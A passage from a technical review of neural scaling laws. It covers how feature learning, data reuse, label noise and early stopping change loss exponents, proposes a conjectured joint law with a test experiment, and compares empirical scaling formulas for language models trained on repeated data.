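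$$p_{\rm feature}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{2p}{1+p}& p<1\\[4pt] p& p\ge1.\end{cases}$$

The condition $p=1$, or $a=b+1$, separates targets inside the kernel's function space from those outside it, because the target's squared norm, $\sum_jf_j^2/\mu_j=\sum_j j^{b-a}$, is finite only for $a>b+1$. A two-layer linear network needs larger weights to represent a function with a larger norm, and its kernel grows roughly in proportion to that norm. For an easy target the norm is finite, so the growth stops and feature learning speeds up training only by a constant factor.

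For a hard target, the kernel never stops growing. After the network learns $k$ directions, the norm is about $k^{(1+b-a)/2}$, so the kernel has grown by a factor of $K\approx k^{(1+b-a)/2}$. A kernel that is $K$ times larger acts like $K$ times more training time, so $k\approx(\tau K)^{1/b}$. Solving the two equations gives $\tau K\approx\tau^{2/(1+p)}$, and putting this effective time into the kernel law gives the exponent $2p/(1+p)$.

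| Task | Kernel exponent | Exponent with feature learning | Extra time to halve the risk, kernel | Extra time to halve the risk, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1.15$, $b=2$ | 0.075 | 0.14 | 10,000-fold | 140-fold |
| $a=1.5$, $b=2$ | 0.25 | 0.40 | 16-fold | 5.7-fold |
| $a=2.5$, $b=1.5$ | 1 | 1 | 2-fold | 2-fold |

The first row uses the estimates for CIFAR-5M. The exponent can at most double, and only for the hardest tasks. A network whose features change slowly follows the kernel law at first. If the features evolve at a relative rate $\rho$, the network leaves this law at a time of order $\rho^{-1/(1-p_{\rm feature})}$, which is about 46 for $\rho=0.1$ in the second row.

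The width floor does not change, because the model can only reweight the directions its initial features span. Balancing the faster time law against this floor raises the compute exponent for hard tasks from $(a-1)/(b+1)$ to $2(a-1)/(a+b+1)$. For CIFAR-5M, the exponent rises from 0.05 to 0.07.

Experiments with nonlinear networks largely match the predictions. Four-layer perceptrons fitting functions on a circle followed the predicted time exponents for tasks with $p$ between 0.1 and 1.5, including no improvement for $p$ above 1. Convolutional networks also followed the prediction on an enlarged set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, the loss followed the prediction at first but later fell faster, so reweighting the initial features explains only part of what these networks do.

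Other mechanisms give time exponents that do not depend on the data. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a small network that stores features in overlapping directions has a fitted exponent close to 1 regardless of how the input features decay. In the same paper's sequential regime, however, the exponent varies with the data. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives an exponent of 1/3 from the output layer and loss function of language models, if the distributions to be learned are concentrated on a few outcomes. A measured time exponent is therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism unless the experimenter also varies the data.

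### Inputs with uneven variances

Real inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and this changes both the plateau and what follows it. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) analyses gradient flow for phase retrieval, where the target is a single quadratic feature, $y=\langle x,w^*\rangle^2$. The variance of the $i$-th input direction falls as $i^{-b}$ with $b>1$, and the entries of $w^*$ all have the same typical size.

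With equal variances, the neuron's size and its overlap with the target describe the whole run. With unequal variances, each such quantity depends on another that weights the high-variance directions more heavily, so the equations form an infinite chain. Braun and colleagues solve them in three phases. The overlap first grows from its random initial value of about $d^{-1/2}$. This takes a time of order $\log d$, as with equal variances, although the growth is faster for larger $b$. The overlap then converges slowly, coming within $\varepsilon$ of its final value in a time of at most order $\varepsilon^{-2b/(b-1)}\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In the last phase, each weight approaches its target at a rate proportional to its own input variance.

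The error they track is the average squared error in the weights, which is very different from the excess risk. The weight error counts every direction equally and stays near its plateau until a time of order $d^b$. The excess risk multiplies each squared error by the variance of that input direction. Applying the last-phase equations to it gives

$$R\propto\sum_i i^{-b}e^{-c\,\tau i^{-b}}\propto\tau^{-(b-1)/b},$$

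which is the kernel law for $a=b$. With $b=2$ and $d=10{,}000$, a training time of 10,000 in the last phase lowers the weight error by about 6 percent. By then the excess risk is about 0.2 percent of its value at the start of training. The same estimate suggests that the overlap converges in a time of order $\varepsilon^{-b/(b-1)}$, so the proven bound may be loose by a square.

After the plateau, this nonlinear problem behaves like a linear one. No theorem covers a target with many features of unequal strength on inputs with unequal variances, and Ren and colleagues list this case as an open extension. The results also assume gradient flow on unlimited data.

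### Reusing a batch

In linear models, repeating an example helps at most as much as adding a fresh one, but for hard features it can help far more. One-pass training needs $d^{k-1}$ examples because a single gradient step uses only part of the information in each example, and a second step on the same example uses information that the first one missed.

Suppose that a neuron with weights $w$ takes a step on the example $(x,y)$, and that its own output is still negligible. The step adds $\eta\,y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x$ to the weights, where $\sigma'$ is the derivative of the activation. On the next step with the same example, the neuron's input has shifted by $\eta|x|^2y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)$. Since $|x|^2\approx d$, a step size of order $1/d$ makes this shift of order 1. The second gradient is

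$$y\,\sigma'\big(w\cdot x+\eta|x|^2\,y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\big)\,x,$$

and expanding it in powers of the shift produces terms in $y^2$, $y^3$ and so on. A fresh example would give no such terms, because its label is unrelated to the previous step.

Powers of the label can have a lower information exponent than the label itself. If $y$ is the normalised fourth-degree polynomial in $z$, then

$$y^2=1+4(z^2-1)+\text{terms of degree 4 and above},$$

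so the squared label has information exponent 2. The neuron now escapes its plateau as it would with a quadratic activation, in a time that grows only as $\log d$.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, showed that two steps on the same large batch can find many directions that gradient descent on fresh batches cannot find in a fixed number of steps. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, similarly proved that SGD using each example twice learns almost all directions in about $d\log d$ steps. The exceptions include sparse parities, whose labels are products of a few signs. Every power of such a label equals either 1 or the label itself, so reusing examples provides no new information.

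At $d=1{,}000$ and $k=4$, ignoring constants, one-pass SGD needs about $10^9$ examples to find a strong feature, while SGD that uses each example twice needs about 7,000. Full-batch gradient descent also reuses its data, so the one-pass requirement does not apply to it. When training reuses examples, the number of examples and the number of updates separately limit which features the network can find.

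It is an open question how reuse changes the exponents for a target with many features, but the argument above suggests a conjecture. The squared label contains feature $j$ with strength $s_j^2$ instead of $s_j$, since the products of different features contribute nothing of degree 2. The plateau would then last on the order of $\log(d)/s_j^2$, and the time exponent would be $(2\gamma-1)/(2\gamma)$, half the one-pass value. Each feature would still appear sooner than without reuse if $s_j$ exceeds about $\log(d)/d$, which is 0.007 at $d=1{,}000$. The conjecture assumes that the squared term dominates the higher powers and that learned features drop out of the error as they do in one-pass training. It does not account for the noise that a network fits when it trains for long on a limited dataset.

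## Stopping a feature-learning network on limited noisy data

For linear models, the bias and variance formulas give the excess risk at every sample size and training time. No published theorem does this for networks that learn features when the target has many features of unequal strength and the labels are noisy. The available results cover parts of the problem and together suggest a joint law in sample size and training time, stated below as a conjecture.

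### What existing theory covers

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) comes closest to covering this case. It studies gradient flow on a fixed noisy dataset for a network with squared activations. The widths of the network and the target grow in proportion to the input dimension $d$, and the number of examples $n$ grows as $d^2$. Late in training, with weight decay, the network behaves as if it were fitting the target's weight matrix with random noise added. The variance of this noise is proportional to $(R+\Delta)/n$, where $R$ is the current excess risk and $\Delta$ is the variance of the label noise, so what the network has not yet learned acts as extra noise.

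The predictions closely match gradient descent at $d=100$, but Martin and colleagues assume that the network forgets the early part of its run, which is the part that matters for early stopping. They also assume target features of comparable strength, and note that a power-law target would need corrections. They derive one new exponent in time. With weight decay and enough neurons, the average squared distance to the final weights falls as $\tau^{-3}$, but in networks too narrow to reach the best solution it falls only as $\tau^{-1}$.

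Two other papers give joint laws, but neither covers feature learning on noisy data. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, treat a task as a list of independent patterns and take the excess risk as the largest of three terms, for model size, data and training time. Their data term comes from patterns that never appear in the sample, so label noise plays no part. They also assume that the patterns barely interact. Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, derives a bound for transformers that first falls exponentially with compute $C$ and then as $C^{-1/7}$. The derivation keeps the network close to a fixed kernel, so it does not describe feature learning.

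### A conjectured joint law

Consider a quadratic network that starts from very small weights and trains by gradient flow on the averaged loss. At first the gradient depends on the data only through the matrix

$$M=\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_ix_i^\top-I),$$

whose average is the target matrix, with eigenvalues $s_j=j^{-\gamma}$. Label noise adds a random symmetric matrix to this average. Its eigenvalues fill the interval from $-2\nu$ to $2\nu$, where $\nu=\sqrt{\Delta/(4n_{\rm eff})}$ and $n_{\rm eff}=n/d$, as before.

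The network's weights grow along each eigenvector of $M$ at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue $\mu$, and level off once they match $\mu$. In suitable units of time, this takes $1/\mu$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. By time $\tau$, the network has therefore fitted every direction with an eigenvalue above $1/\tau$, whether it comes from a feature or from noise.

Without noise, the network would have learned about $\tau^{1/\gamma}$ features by then. Noise limits how many it can ever find. By a standard result on random matrices, a feature of strength $s>\nu$ gives $M$ an eigenvalue $s+\nu^2/s$, which always lies above $2\nu$. Weaker features stay hidden in the noise, so the dataset reveals about $n_{\rm eff}^{1/(2\gamma)}$ features, as before, and the network fits all of them before it fits any noise. Noise enters at $\tau=1/(2\nu)=\sqrt{n_{\rm eff}/\Delta}$. Up to that time the conjecture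 is

$$R\approx\max\Big\{\tau^{-(2\gamma-1)/\gamma},\;n_{\rm eff}^{-(2\gamma-1)/(2\gamma)}\Big\},\qquad \tau^*\propto n_{\rm eff}^{1/2}.$$

The two terms are equal at $\tau^*$, and the sample exponent there is the one that tuned weight decay achieves.

The same picture also gives numerical constants. Learning a feature replaces its squared strength $s^2$ in the risk with an error of $2\nu^2+3\nu^4/s^2$, because the noise tilts and stretches the learned direction. This lowers the risk only if $s>\sqrt3\,\nu$, so the best stopping time is $0.87\sqrt{n_{\rm eff}/\Delta}$, slightly before the network starts fitting noise. The table applies these formulas to $\gamma=1$ and $\Delta=0.5$, with risks as percentages of the initial risk. Its last column gives the risk that fitted noise would contribute after unlimited training at $d=1{,}000$. Martin and colleagues' equations give this risk as $\Delta/(4n_{\rm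 eff}/d-1)$ when the target has few features relative to $d$ and the network has at least $d/2$ neurons.

| $n_{\rm eff}$ | Best stopping time | Features learned | Risk at the best time | Risk at $\tau=10$ | Fitted noise after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 16 | 6.5% | 7.1% | – |
| 400 | 24 | 32 | 3.3% | 6.2% | 25% |
| 1,600 | 49 | 65 | 1.6% | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| 6,400 | 98 | 130 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% |

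Quadrupling the sample size halves the best risk and doubles the best stopping time, so the risk falls and the stopping time grows with exponent 1/2 in the sample size. In one long run on a large sample, the risk falls as $1/\tau$, an exponent of 1. If every run stops at $\tau=10$, more data hardly reduces the risk. The first row has no final entry because at that point the network can fit every label exactly and the formula does not apply.

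These are the exponents of a linear model with $a=2\gamma$, $b=\gamma$ and $n_{\rm eff}$ in place of $n$. Stopping late raises the risk more than in a linear model, though, because hundreds of noise directions have similar eigenvalues and enter almost together instead of gradually. At $d=1{,}000$ and $n_{\rm eff}=1{,}600$, stopping at half the best time raises the risk by about 60 percent, and stopping at twice the best time more than doubles it. In the linear example, the increases were 18 and 15 percent.

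Early stopping and weight decay also affect strong features differently. Weight decay tuned to remove the noise subtracts about $2\nu$ from every eigenvalue, which leaves an error of $6\nu^2$ in a strong feature. Early stopping leaves strong features at full size, with an error of $2\nu^2$ in each. For $\gamma=1$, the total risk over all features is about three quarters as large with early stopping as with tuned weight decay, and the exponent is the same.

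### Do features interfere on a finite sample?

The argument assumes that $M$ is fixed and its eigen-directions are independent. Ben Arous and colleagues proved, for unlimited data only, that interaction between features doesn't change the order in which they are learned. On a finite sample, Martin and colleagues found that the error from features not yet learned adds to the noise, so $\Delta$ in the formula for $\nu$ becomes $R+\Delta$. For $\gamma=1$ the risk falls as $1/\tau$, and if the sample is large, label noise dominates well before $\tau^*$.

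We can check this argument on clean labels, where $R$ is the only source of noise. The weakest feature the network can find then satisfies $K^{-2\gamma}\approx K^{1-2\gamma}/n_{\rm eff}$, so $K\approx n_{\rm eff}$ and the risk falls as $n_{\rm eff}^{-(2\gamma-1)}$. Defilippis and colleagues found the same exponent for the minimiser with clean labels.

Reusing the data causes a second kind of interference, because the network's response to the sample changes the gradients it later receives. The full equations of Martin and colleagues capture this in a memory term, which vanishes as $n/d^2$ grows. Its relative size is roughly the number of weights the network has effectively fitted divided by the number of examples, or $Kd/n=K/n_{\rm eff}$. This ratio is 4 percent at the best stopping time in the third row of the table. The estimate suggests that memory matters little before $\tau^*$ and much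 more afterwards, when the network starts to fit noise in many directions.

Correlated inputs can disrupt the order of learning more seriously. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes the whole path of gradient flow from vanishingly small weights in a diagonal network. The network switches coordinates on one after another, with a pause between jumps, until it reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. The analysis covers almost any dataset, including cases where the number of active coordinates goes down as well as up. With such data, a feature's strength alone does not determine when the network learns it.

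The limit on how many features the data reveal has the strongest support. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) calculates the lowest error any method can reach when the target is drawn from a known random distribution and its feature strengths follow a power law. The sample exponent is $1-1/(2\gamma)$ while more data still reveals new features, and it rises to 1 when more data only refines them. Early stopping can therefore match the exponent of tuned weight decay but cannot improve on it.

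### When a network starts to fit noise

The conjecture depends most on the order in which the network fits features and noise. Montanari and Urbani (2025) examined this order directly in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*. They trained both layers of a network with $m$ neurons by gradient flow on $n$ noisy examples, with a target that depends on a single direction of the $d$-dimensional input. They let $n$, $d$ and then $m$ grow with $n/(md)$ held fixed. Their main figure uses a ratio of 0.3, so the network has about three times as many parameters as examples.

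Montanari and Urbani describe three regimes of training. Within a time of order 1, in their units, the network learns the feature, and its training and test errors stay almost equal. Up to a time of order $m$, the training error falls slowly while the test error stays roughly constant. In the last regime, which they call feature unlearning, the network ends up fitting the noisy labels exactly, and its test error rises to that of a kernel method that learned no features. Overfitting is delayed because fitting the noise requires the sum of the absolute second-layer weights to grow from order 1 to order $\sqrt m$, which takes time if the network starts small. Most of the analysis uses mean-field equations for a Gaussian approximation of the network, but they also prove a lower bound on the overfitting time.

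With the ratio $n/(md)$ fixed, $m$ is proportional to $n/d$, so overfitting comes later than feature learning by a factor proportional to $n_{\rm eff}$. The conjecture gives a factor of only $\sqrt{n_{\rm eff}/\Delta}$ for the strongest feature. This network therefore fits noise much later than the conjecture assumes. But the target has one strong feature, so the result doesn't show whether a network would also learn weak features before fitting noise. The activation also has a linear component, which removes the initial plateau.

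Martin and colleagues found instead that learning and overfitting happen on the same timescale. They point to differences in the activation, the target and the order of the limits. The conjecture offers a further explanation. When $n$ is proportional to $d^2$ and all features have comparable strengths, the eigenvalues of features and noise have the same order of magnitude, and so do the times at which the network fits them. With a power-law target, a single run would show both patterns, because the network would learn the strongest feature long before it fits the noise and the weakest detectable features just before.

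In their simulations, overfitting also depended on the sample size. At $d=100$, with 40 neurons, a target of width 30, weak weight decay and noise variance of 0.25 or 0.5, the test error fell and then rose. The rise was mild on small samples and grew with the sample size. With the larger noise variance, more data could increase the test error.

Networks can also fit noise by memorising single examples, but this is slower than fitting the combined noise. Ziyin and colleagues derive a growth rate for each example that is inversely proportional to the number of examples. In the quadratic network, one example contributes an eigenvalue of order $1/n_{\rm eff}$ to $M$, whereas the combined label noise produces eigenvalues of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\rm eff}}$. The collective noise directions therefore set the best stopping time. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step,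 *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) also attributes the lack of memorisation to regularisation by the training dynamics.

### Small initial weights and slow logarithms

If the weights start with size $\epsilon$ along each direction, a direction with eigenvalue $\mu$ takes a time proportional to $\log(\mu/\epsilon)/\mu$ to grow. The conjecture holds only if $\epsilon$ is far below the noise level $\nu$, because otherwise the noise directions have already partly grown by the time the network learns the last useful feature. At $d=1{,}000$ and $n_{\rm eff}=1{,}600$, the growth law implies that noise adds under 1 percent to the best risk if $\epsilon=\nu/1{,}000$, and about 14 percent if $\epsilon=\nu/10$.

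The logarithm also shifts measured exponents. Weaker features start closer to their final size, so they take slightly less time to learn than $1/\mu$ scaling would give. For $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ and $n_{\rm eff}$ between 25 and 3,200, with $\Delta=0.5$, the best stopping time grows with an apparent exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.5. For $\gamma=1$, the risk falls with an apparent time exponent of 1.1 instead of 1. Measured exponents of 0.45 and 1.1 would therefore be consistent with the conjecture.

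Larger initial weights cause a worse problem than contamination. Martin and colleagues ran gradient descent without weight decay from random initial weights of several sizes. When the network could fit its training labels exactly, the final test error depended strongly on the initial size. When there was too much data to fit exactly, the final test error no longer depended on it. They conjecture that, in this second case, training ends in the same state as it would with vanishingly weak weight decay.

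When the target has few features and the labels are clean, the number of examples a network needs can depend heavily on its starting weights. With vanishing weight decay, the network recovers the target from far fewer than $d^2$ examples. Without weight decay, the conjectured requirement is about $d^2/4$ examples for a network with at least $d/2$ neurons, or 2,500 examples at $d=100$. The accompanying simulations start from weights of ordinary size, which give gradient descent little preference for low-rank solutions.

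### Diagonal networks, where theorems exist

Theorems confirm much of the conjecture for diagonal networks. Li and Lin (2024), in *Improving Adaptivity via Over-Parameterization in Sequence Models*, study a learner that observes each coefficient separately, with noise of variance of order $1/n$. The learner represents the $j$-th coefficient as $a_j\beta_j$ and trains both factors. Initially, $\beta_j$ is zero and $a_j^2$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of an initial kernel. Each coefficient has its own loss, so features cannot interfere with one another.

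Li and Lin prove that stopping at a time proportional to $\sqrt n$ gives a risk of at most order $n^{-(2\gamma-1)/(2\gamma)}$, up to logarithms. The result assumes that the initial eigenvalues fall faster than $1/j$ and at least as fast as $j^{-\gamma}$. Both exponents agree with the conjecture, and the stopping time does not depend on $\gamma$. The proof uses the same reasoning as the conjecture: by time $\sqrt n$, coefficients clearly above the noise have grown to nearly their full size, and the rest remain close to where they started. Coefficients within a logarithmic factor of the noise level could fall in either group, which accounts for the logarithm in the bound.

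Training both factors gives the largest advantage when the initial kernel orders the features badly. In Li and Lin's experiment, $\gamma=1$ and the $j$-th strongest feature is at position $j^2$ in the kernel's ordering. The fitted sample exponent was 0.33 for fixed-kernel gradient descent and 0.5 when both factors were trained, as predicted. The best stopping time depends on the number of factors: with $D$ further factors and a suitable initial size, it grows as $n^{(D+1)/(D+2)}$, so one extra factor raises its exponent from 1/2 to 2/3 without changing the risk exponent.

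Li and Lin leave open the case where features interact during training. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (2025) extends the analysis to a different measure of complexity but still keeps the eigenfunctions fixed, and leaves a general theorem for eigenfunctions that change to future work.

For ordinary regression data, where coefficients do interact, the theory covers sparse targets. Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini proved in 2019 that early-stopped gradient descent on a network of this kind can recover a target with $k$ nonzero coefficients at the best possible rate, which is $k/n$ up to logarithms. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, notes that such results need an assumption such as restricted isometry, meaning that the data nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector. *Hard labels sampled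 from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves a similar result for logistic regression, where a well-chosen stopping time brings the active coordinates close to their targets while the others stay small. That stopping time depends on the smallest active coefficient, which an experimenter would not know.

### Early stopping compared with an L1 penalty

Weight decay on a diagonal network amounts to an L1 (LASSO) penalty, and Berthier proves that early stopping is closely linked to the same penalty. Let $t$ be the training time, $\epsilon$ the initial size of the coefficients and $\hat\tau=2t/\log(1/\epsilon)$. As $\epsilon\to0$, the time-averaged coefficients minimise the LASSO objective with penalty $1/\hat\tau$. In this limit, the averages from a single run give the LASSO solutions for every penalty.

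When the inputs are uncorrelated, each coefficient evolves independently towards its least-squares value $z$. It stays near zero until $\hat\tau=1/|z|$ and then jumps to $z$. A coefficient with $z=0.5$ jumps at $\hat\tau=2$. By $\hat\tau=5$ its current value is 0.5, but its average is 0.3, which is what the LASSO with penalty 0.2 gives. The average shrinks large coefficients, as weight decay does, while the current weights do not. The same difference gives early stopping a smaller constant in the conjecture. Vaškevičius and colleagues had noticed that the training path differs from the LASSO's solutions, and Berthier attributes the difference in shape to averaging.

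The theorem is exact only if every coefficient of the LASSO solution, multiplied by the inverse penalty, moves in one direction as the penalty weakens. This held in 76 percent of 1,000 random problems with four coefficients and three examples. For cases where it fails, Berthier proves a bound on how far the average is from optimal. In Berthier's plotted simulations, the gap stayed below 4 percent of the optimal objective. Label noise combined with finite steps weakens the link further. *Closed-form $\ell_r$ norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (2025) suggests that this combination spreads weight onto irrelevant coordinates early in training and makes the solution less sparse.

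For quadratic networks, the equivalent penalty is the sum of the eigenvalues, or nuclear norm. Berthier points out that this norm does not describe the implicit bias of matrix factorisation, so the theorem for diagonal networks does not carry over. The conjecture requires only that gradient descent learns eigen-directions in order of size until it stops, regardless of the exact fit it would eventually reach. Early stopping and the penalty could therefore give the same exponents even though the fully trained solutions differ.

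### Where early stopping can matter

Early stopping improves the exponent only at sample sizes where unregularised training does lasting harm. With weak weight decay, the harm starts at $n_\times$, the sample size at which the error from learned noise exceeds the error from hidden features. For $\gamma=1$ and $d=1{,}000$, $n_\times$ is about 22 in the quadratic network and about 330 in the diagonal network, where Defilippis and colleagues put it at $(\log d)^{(4\gamma-1)/(2\gamma-1)}$. Below these sizes, the fully trained network already has the best exponent, and stopping early could only improve the constant. Without weight decay, the fully trained state depends on the initial weights, so this boundary is less certain.

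Training to convergence is optimal once $n_{\rm eff}$ far exceeds $d^{2\gamma}$, which is a million for $\gamma=1$ and $d=1{,}000$, but the practical benefit of stopping early ends at a much smaller $n_{\rm eff}$. The formulas behind the table imply that at $n_{\rm eff}\approx4{,}000$ fitted noise adds as much risk as the early-stopped network has in total, and that it adds less at larger $n_{\rm eff}$. Stopping early helps most near the interpolation peak at $n_{\rm eff}=d/4$.

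### An experiment that would decide

A suitable test is to train quadratic networks with $d=400$ and $d=800$ neurons on Gaussian inputs, with label noise of variance 0.5. The target's feature strengths are $j^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma=1$ or $1.5$. The effective sample size $n_{\rm eff}$ runs from 25 to 3,200, doubling at each step, and the initial size $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$. The largest dataset has 2.56 million examples, which take up about 8 gigabytes in single precision. When $\gamma=1$, the $d=400$ runs should go no higher than $n_{\rm eff}=800$, to keep the number of detectable features below $d/8$.

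Each dataset needs two kinds of run. The first uses full-batch gradient descent without weight decay and records the excess risk from the start until well past its minimum. The second trains to convergence with several weight decays and keeps the best result. Because the inputs are Gaussian, the excess risk is twice the sum of squared differences between the entries of the learned and target matrices, so it can be computed without held-out data. Averaging over several random datasets would smooth out the steps from individual features, particularly for $\gamma=1.5$, where only about four features are detectable in the smallest sample.

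| Slope on logarithmic axes | Prediction for $\gamma=1$ | Prediction for $\gamma=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk with time, before the minimum, largest sample | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Fall in the lowest early-stopped risk with $n_{\rm eff}$ | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Fall in the risk with tuned weight decay with $n_{\rm eff}$ | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Growth of the best stopping time with $n_{\rm eff}$ | 0.45 | 0.45 |

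The first and last rows include the logarithmic correction. Plotting all the curves together would test the joint law more directly. For $\gamma=1$, the horizontal axis is $\tau/\sqrt{n_{\rm eff}}$, with $\tau$ first divided by the measured logarithm, and the vertical axis is the risk times $\sqrt{n_{\rm eff}}$. Curves for different sample sizes should coincide up to their minima and then separate, because the risk added by fitting noise depends on $n_{\rm eff}/d$.

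The conjecture fails if the early-stopped risk falls with an exponent at least 0.1 below that of tuned weight decay at both dimensions. Over the 128-fold range of sample sizes, a gap of 0.1 changes the risk by a factor of 1.6, which is measurable. This would mean that the network fits noise before the weaker features, or that features interfere more than estimated above. If the gap shrinks between $d=400$ and $d=800$, it may be a finite-size effect, and testing that would require larger networks.

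The conjecture could be wrong about the stopping time but still right about the risk exponents. If the growth exponent is near 1, as the single-feature results of Montanari and Urbani suggest, the network would fit noise later than conjectured. The risk would then level off at $\tau\approx\sqrt{n_{\rm eff}}$ and stay flat for a while before rising. A stopping exponent that differs between $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=1.5$ would be more damaging, because it would contradict the assumption that features and noise of equal strength grow at the same rate.

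## Exponents measured in trained networks, and what they imply for extrapolation

The best-known scaling laws for language models do not separate training time from sample size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the first joint formula for loss in terms of parameters and dataset size, and it has no variable for the length of training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula now named after their Chinchilla model,

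$$L=L_\infty+A\,m^{-p_m}+B\,n^{-p_n},$$

where $L_\infty$ is a fitted loss floor. Their runs saw each token once, so the exponent they found for $n$, 0.28, combines the benefit of more data with the benefit of more updates.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, tried to separate the effects of total tokens processed and distinct tokens in 245 of these runs by fitting a power law for each. The 95 percent interval for the exponent ran from 0.11 to 5.1 for total tokens and from 0.08 to 5.1 for distinct tokens. Runs that repeat their data, or that train models of several sizes on small datasets, can narrow these intervals.

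### One formula for parameters, examples and training

Let $S$ be the total number of examples a run processes, counting repeats, so that $S=nE$ after $E$ epochs. Bryant and Liu's formula is

$$L=L_\infty+(L_0-L_\infty)\frac{h}{1+h},\qquad h=\frac{A}{m^{p_m}}+\frac{B}{S^{p_S}}+C\,\frac{m^{q}}{n^{p_n}}.$$

The three terms of $h$ stand for a model that is too small, a run that is too short and a dataset that is too small for the model. $L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which for next-token prediction is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. When $h$ is small and $S=n$, the formula is close to the Chinchilla formula.

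They trained four kinds of network on repeated data: perceptrons on handwritten digits (MNIST), residual networks on CIFAR-100 images, Fourier neural operators on a fluid-flow equation (Darcy flow), and transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. They also refitted published language-model runs, including the repeated-data runs from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) and 400 single-pass runs from Farseer (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The last three columns of the table give each formula's typical error in the logarithm of the loss when it predicts the tenth of the runs that used the most compute from the rest. An error of 0.06 means the predicted loss is off by about 6 percent.

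| Runs | Exponent for $S$ | Exponent for $n$ | Error, three resources | Error, Chinchilla | Error, Muennighoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.23 (1.11–1.74) | 0.58 (0.58–0.59) | 0.127 | 0.331 | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.31 (0.90–1.79) | 1.22 (1.10–1.37) | 0.083 | 0.156 | 0.091 |
| Darcy flow | 0.67 (0.56–0.78) | 0.68 (0.66–0.70) | 0.169 | 0.322 | 0.195 |
| TinyStories | 0.58 (0.52–0.70) | 0.48 (0.46–0.51) | 0.183 | 0.167 | 0.079 |
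| Muennighoff | 0.93 (0.82–1.09) | 0.85 (0.69–1.61) | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.083 |
| Hoffmann | 1.30 (0.11–5.11) | 0.18 (0.08–5.10) | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| Farseer | 0.43 (0.38–0.49) | 0.16 (0.15–0.26) | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

Across all nine sets of runs, including two that the table omits, the three-resource formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests of extrapolation to more compute or more data. One of the two exceptions was on TinyStories, where some runs repeated their data thousands of times. There, Muennighoff's formula predicted the high-compute runs with less than half the error of the three-resource formula.

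Bryant and Liu define $L$ as the early-stopped loss, the lowest validation loss at any checkpoint. It can never rise with longer training, so the formula does not measure how much stopping late increases the loss. They followed this definition exactly for MNIST, but in the other three experiments they recorded the loss at the end of each run, after a short learning-rate decay.

The exponents in the table describe $h$, and the excess loss falls more slowly than $h$ does. At the centre of the CIFAR-100 data, $h$ is about 0.7 and the dataset term makes up 88 percent of it, so the local exponent of the excess loss in $n$ is $1.22\times0.88/1.7\approx0.63$. The difference between the two exponents matters when comparing with linear theory, in which noisy labels keep the early-stopped sample exponent below 1.

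The ratio $p_n/p_S$ is easier to compare with theory. The training and dataset terms are equal when $S\propto n^{p_n/p_S}$, so the ratio corresponds to the exponent of the best stopping time, which is $b/a$ for noisy labels. For the five sets of runs that repeat data, the ratio is 0.48, 0.93, 1.02, 0.83 and 0.92, in the order of the table. In the linear theory, a ratio of at most 1 means the problem is easy. However, the interval for Muennighoff's runs includes ratios well above 1, and other measurements on language models suggest such a ratio.

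### Repeated tokens in language models

Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of tokens with an effective number,

$$n_{\rm eff}=n\Big[1+\rho\big(1-e^{-(E-1)/\rho}\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is a fitted constant. The first repeats count almost fully and later ones less and less, up to a ceiling of $n(1+\rho)$. At a fixed compute budget, they found up to about four epochs nearly as good as fresh data.

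Later work has confirmed the value of the first few epochs but not the formula. Yan and colleagues point out that it leaves a noticeable gap to the measurements. A larger problem is that $n_{\rm eff}$ never decreases, so the formula cannot describe a model that gets worse with repetition. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, counted every repeated token as new in the Chinchilla formula and added a penalty for overfitting, in its simplest form

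$$P\,(E-1)\,\frac{m}{n}.$$

They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. Even this one-constant penalty fitted both their own runs and Muennighoff's much better than Muennighoff's formula did.

The two papers also gave opposite advice on how to use extra compute on a fixed dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues favoured smaller models and more epochs, whereas Lovelace and colleagues favoured larger models and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the difference to the baseline Chinchilla constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from Hoffmann's runs. These constants explain only 71 percent of the variance among Muennighoff's single-epoch runs. Refitting them raises this to 99 percent and removes the disagreement.

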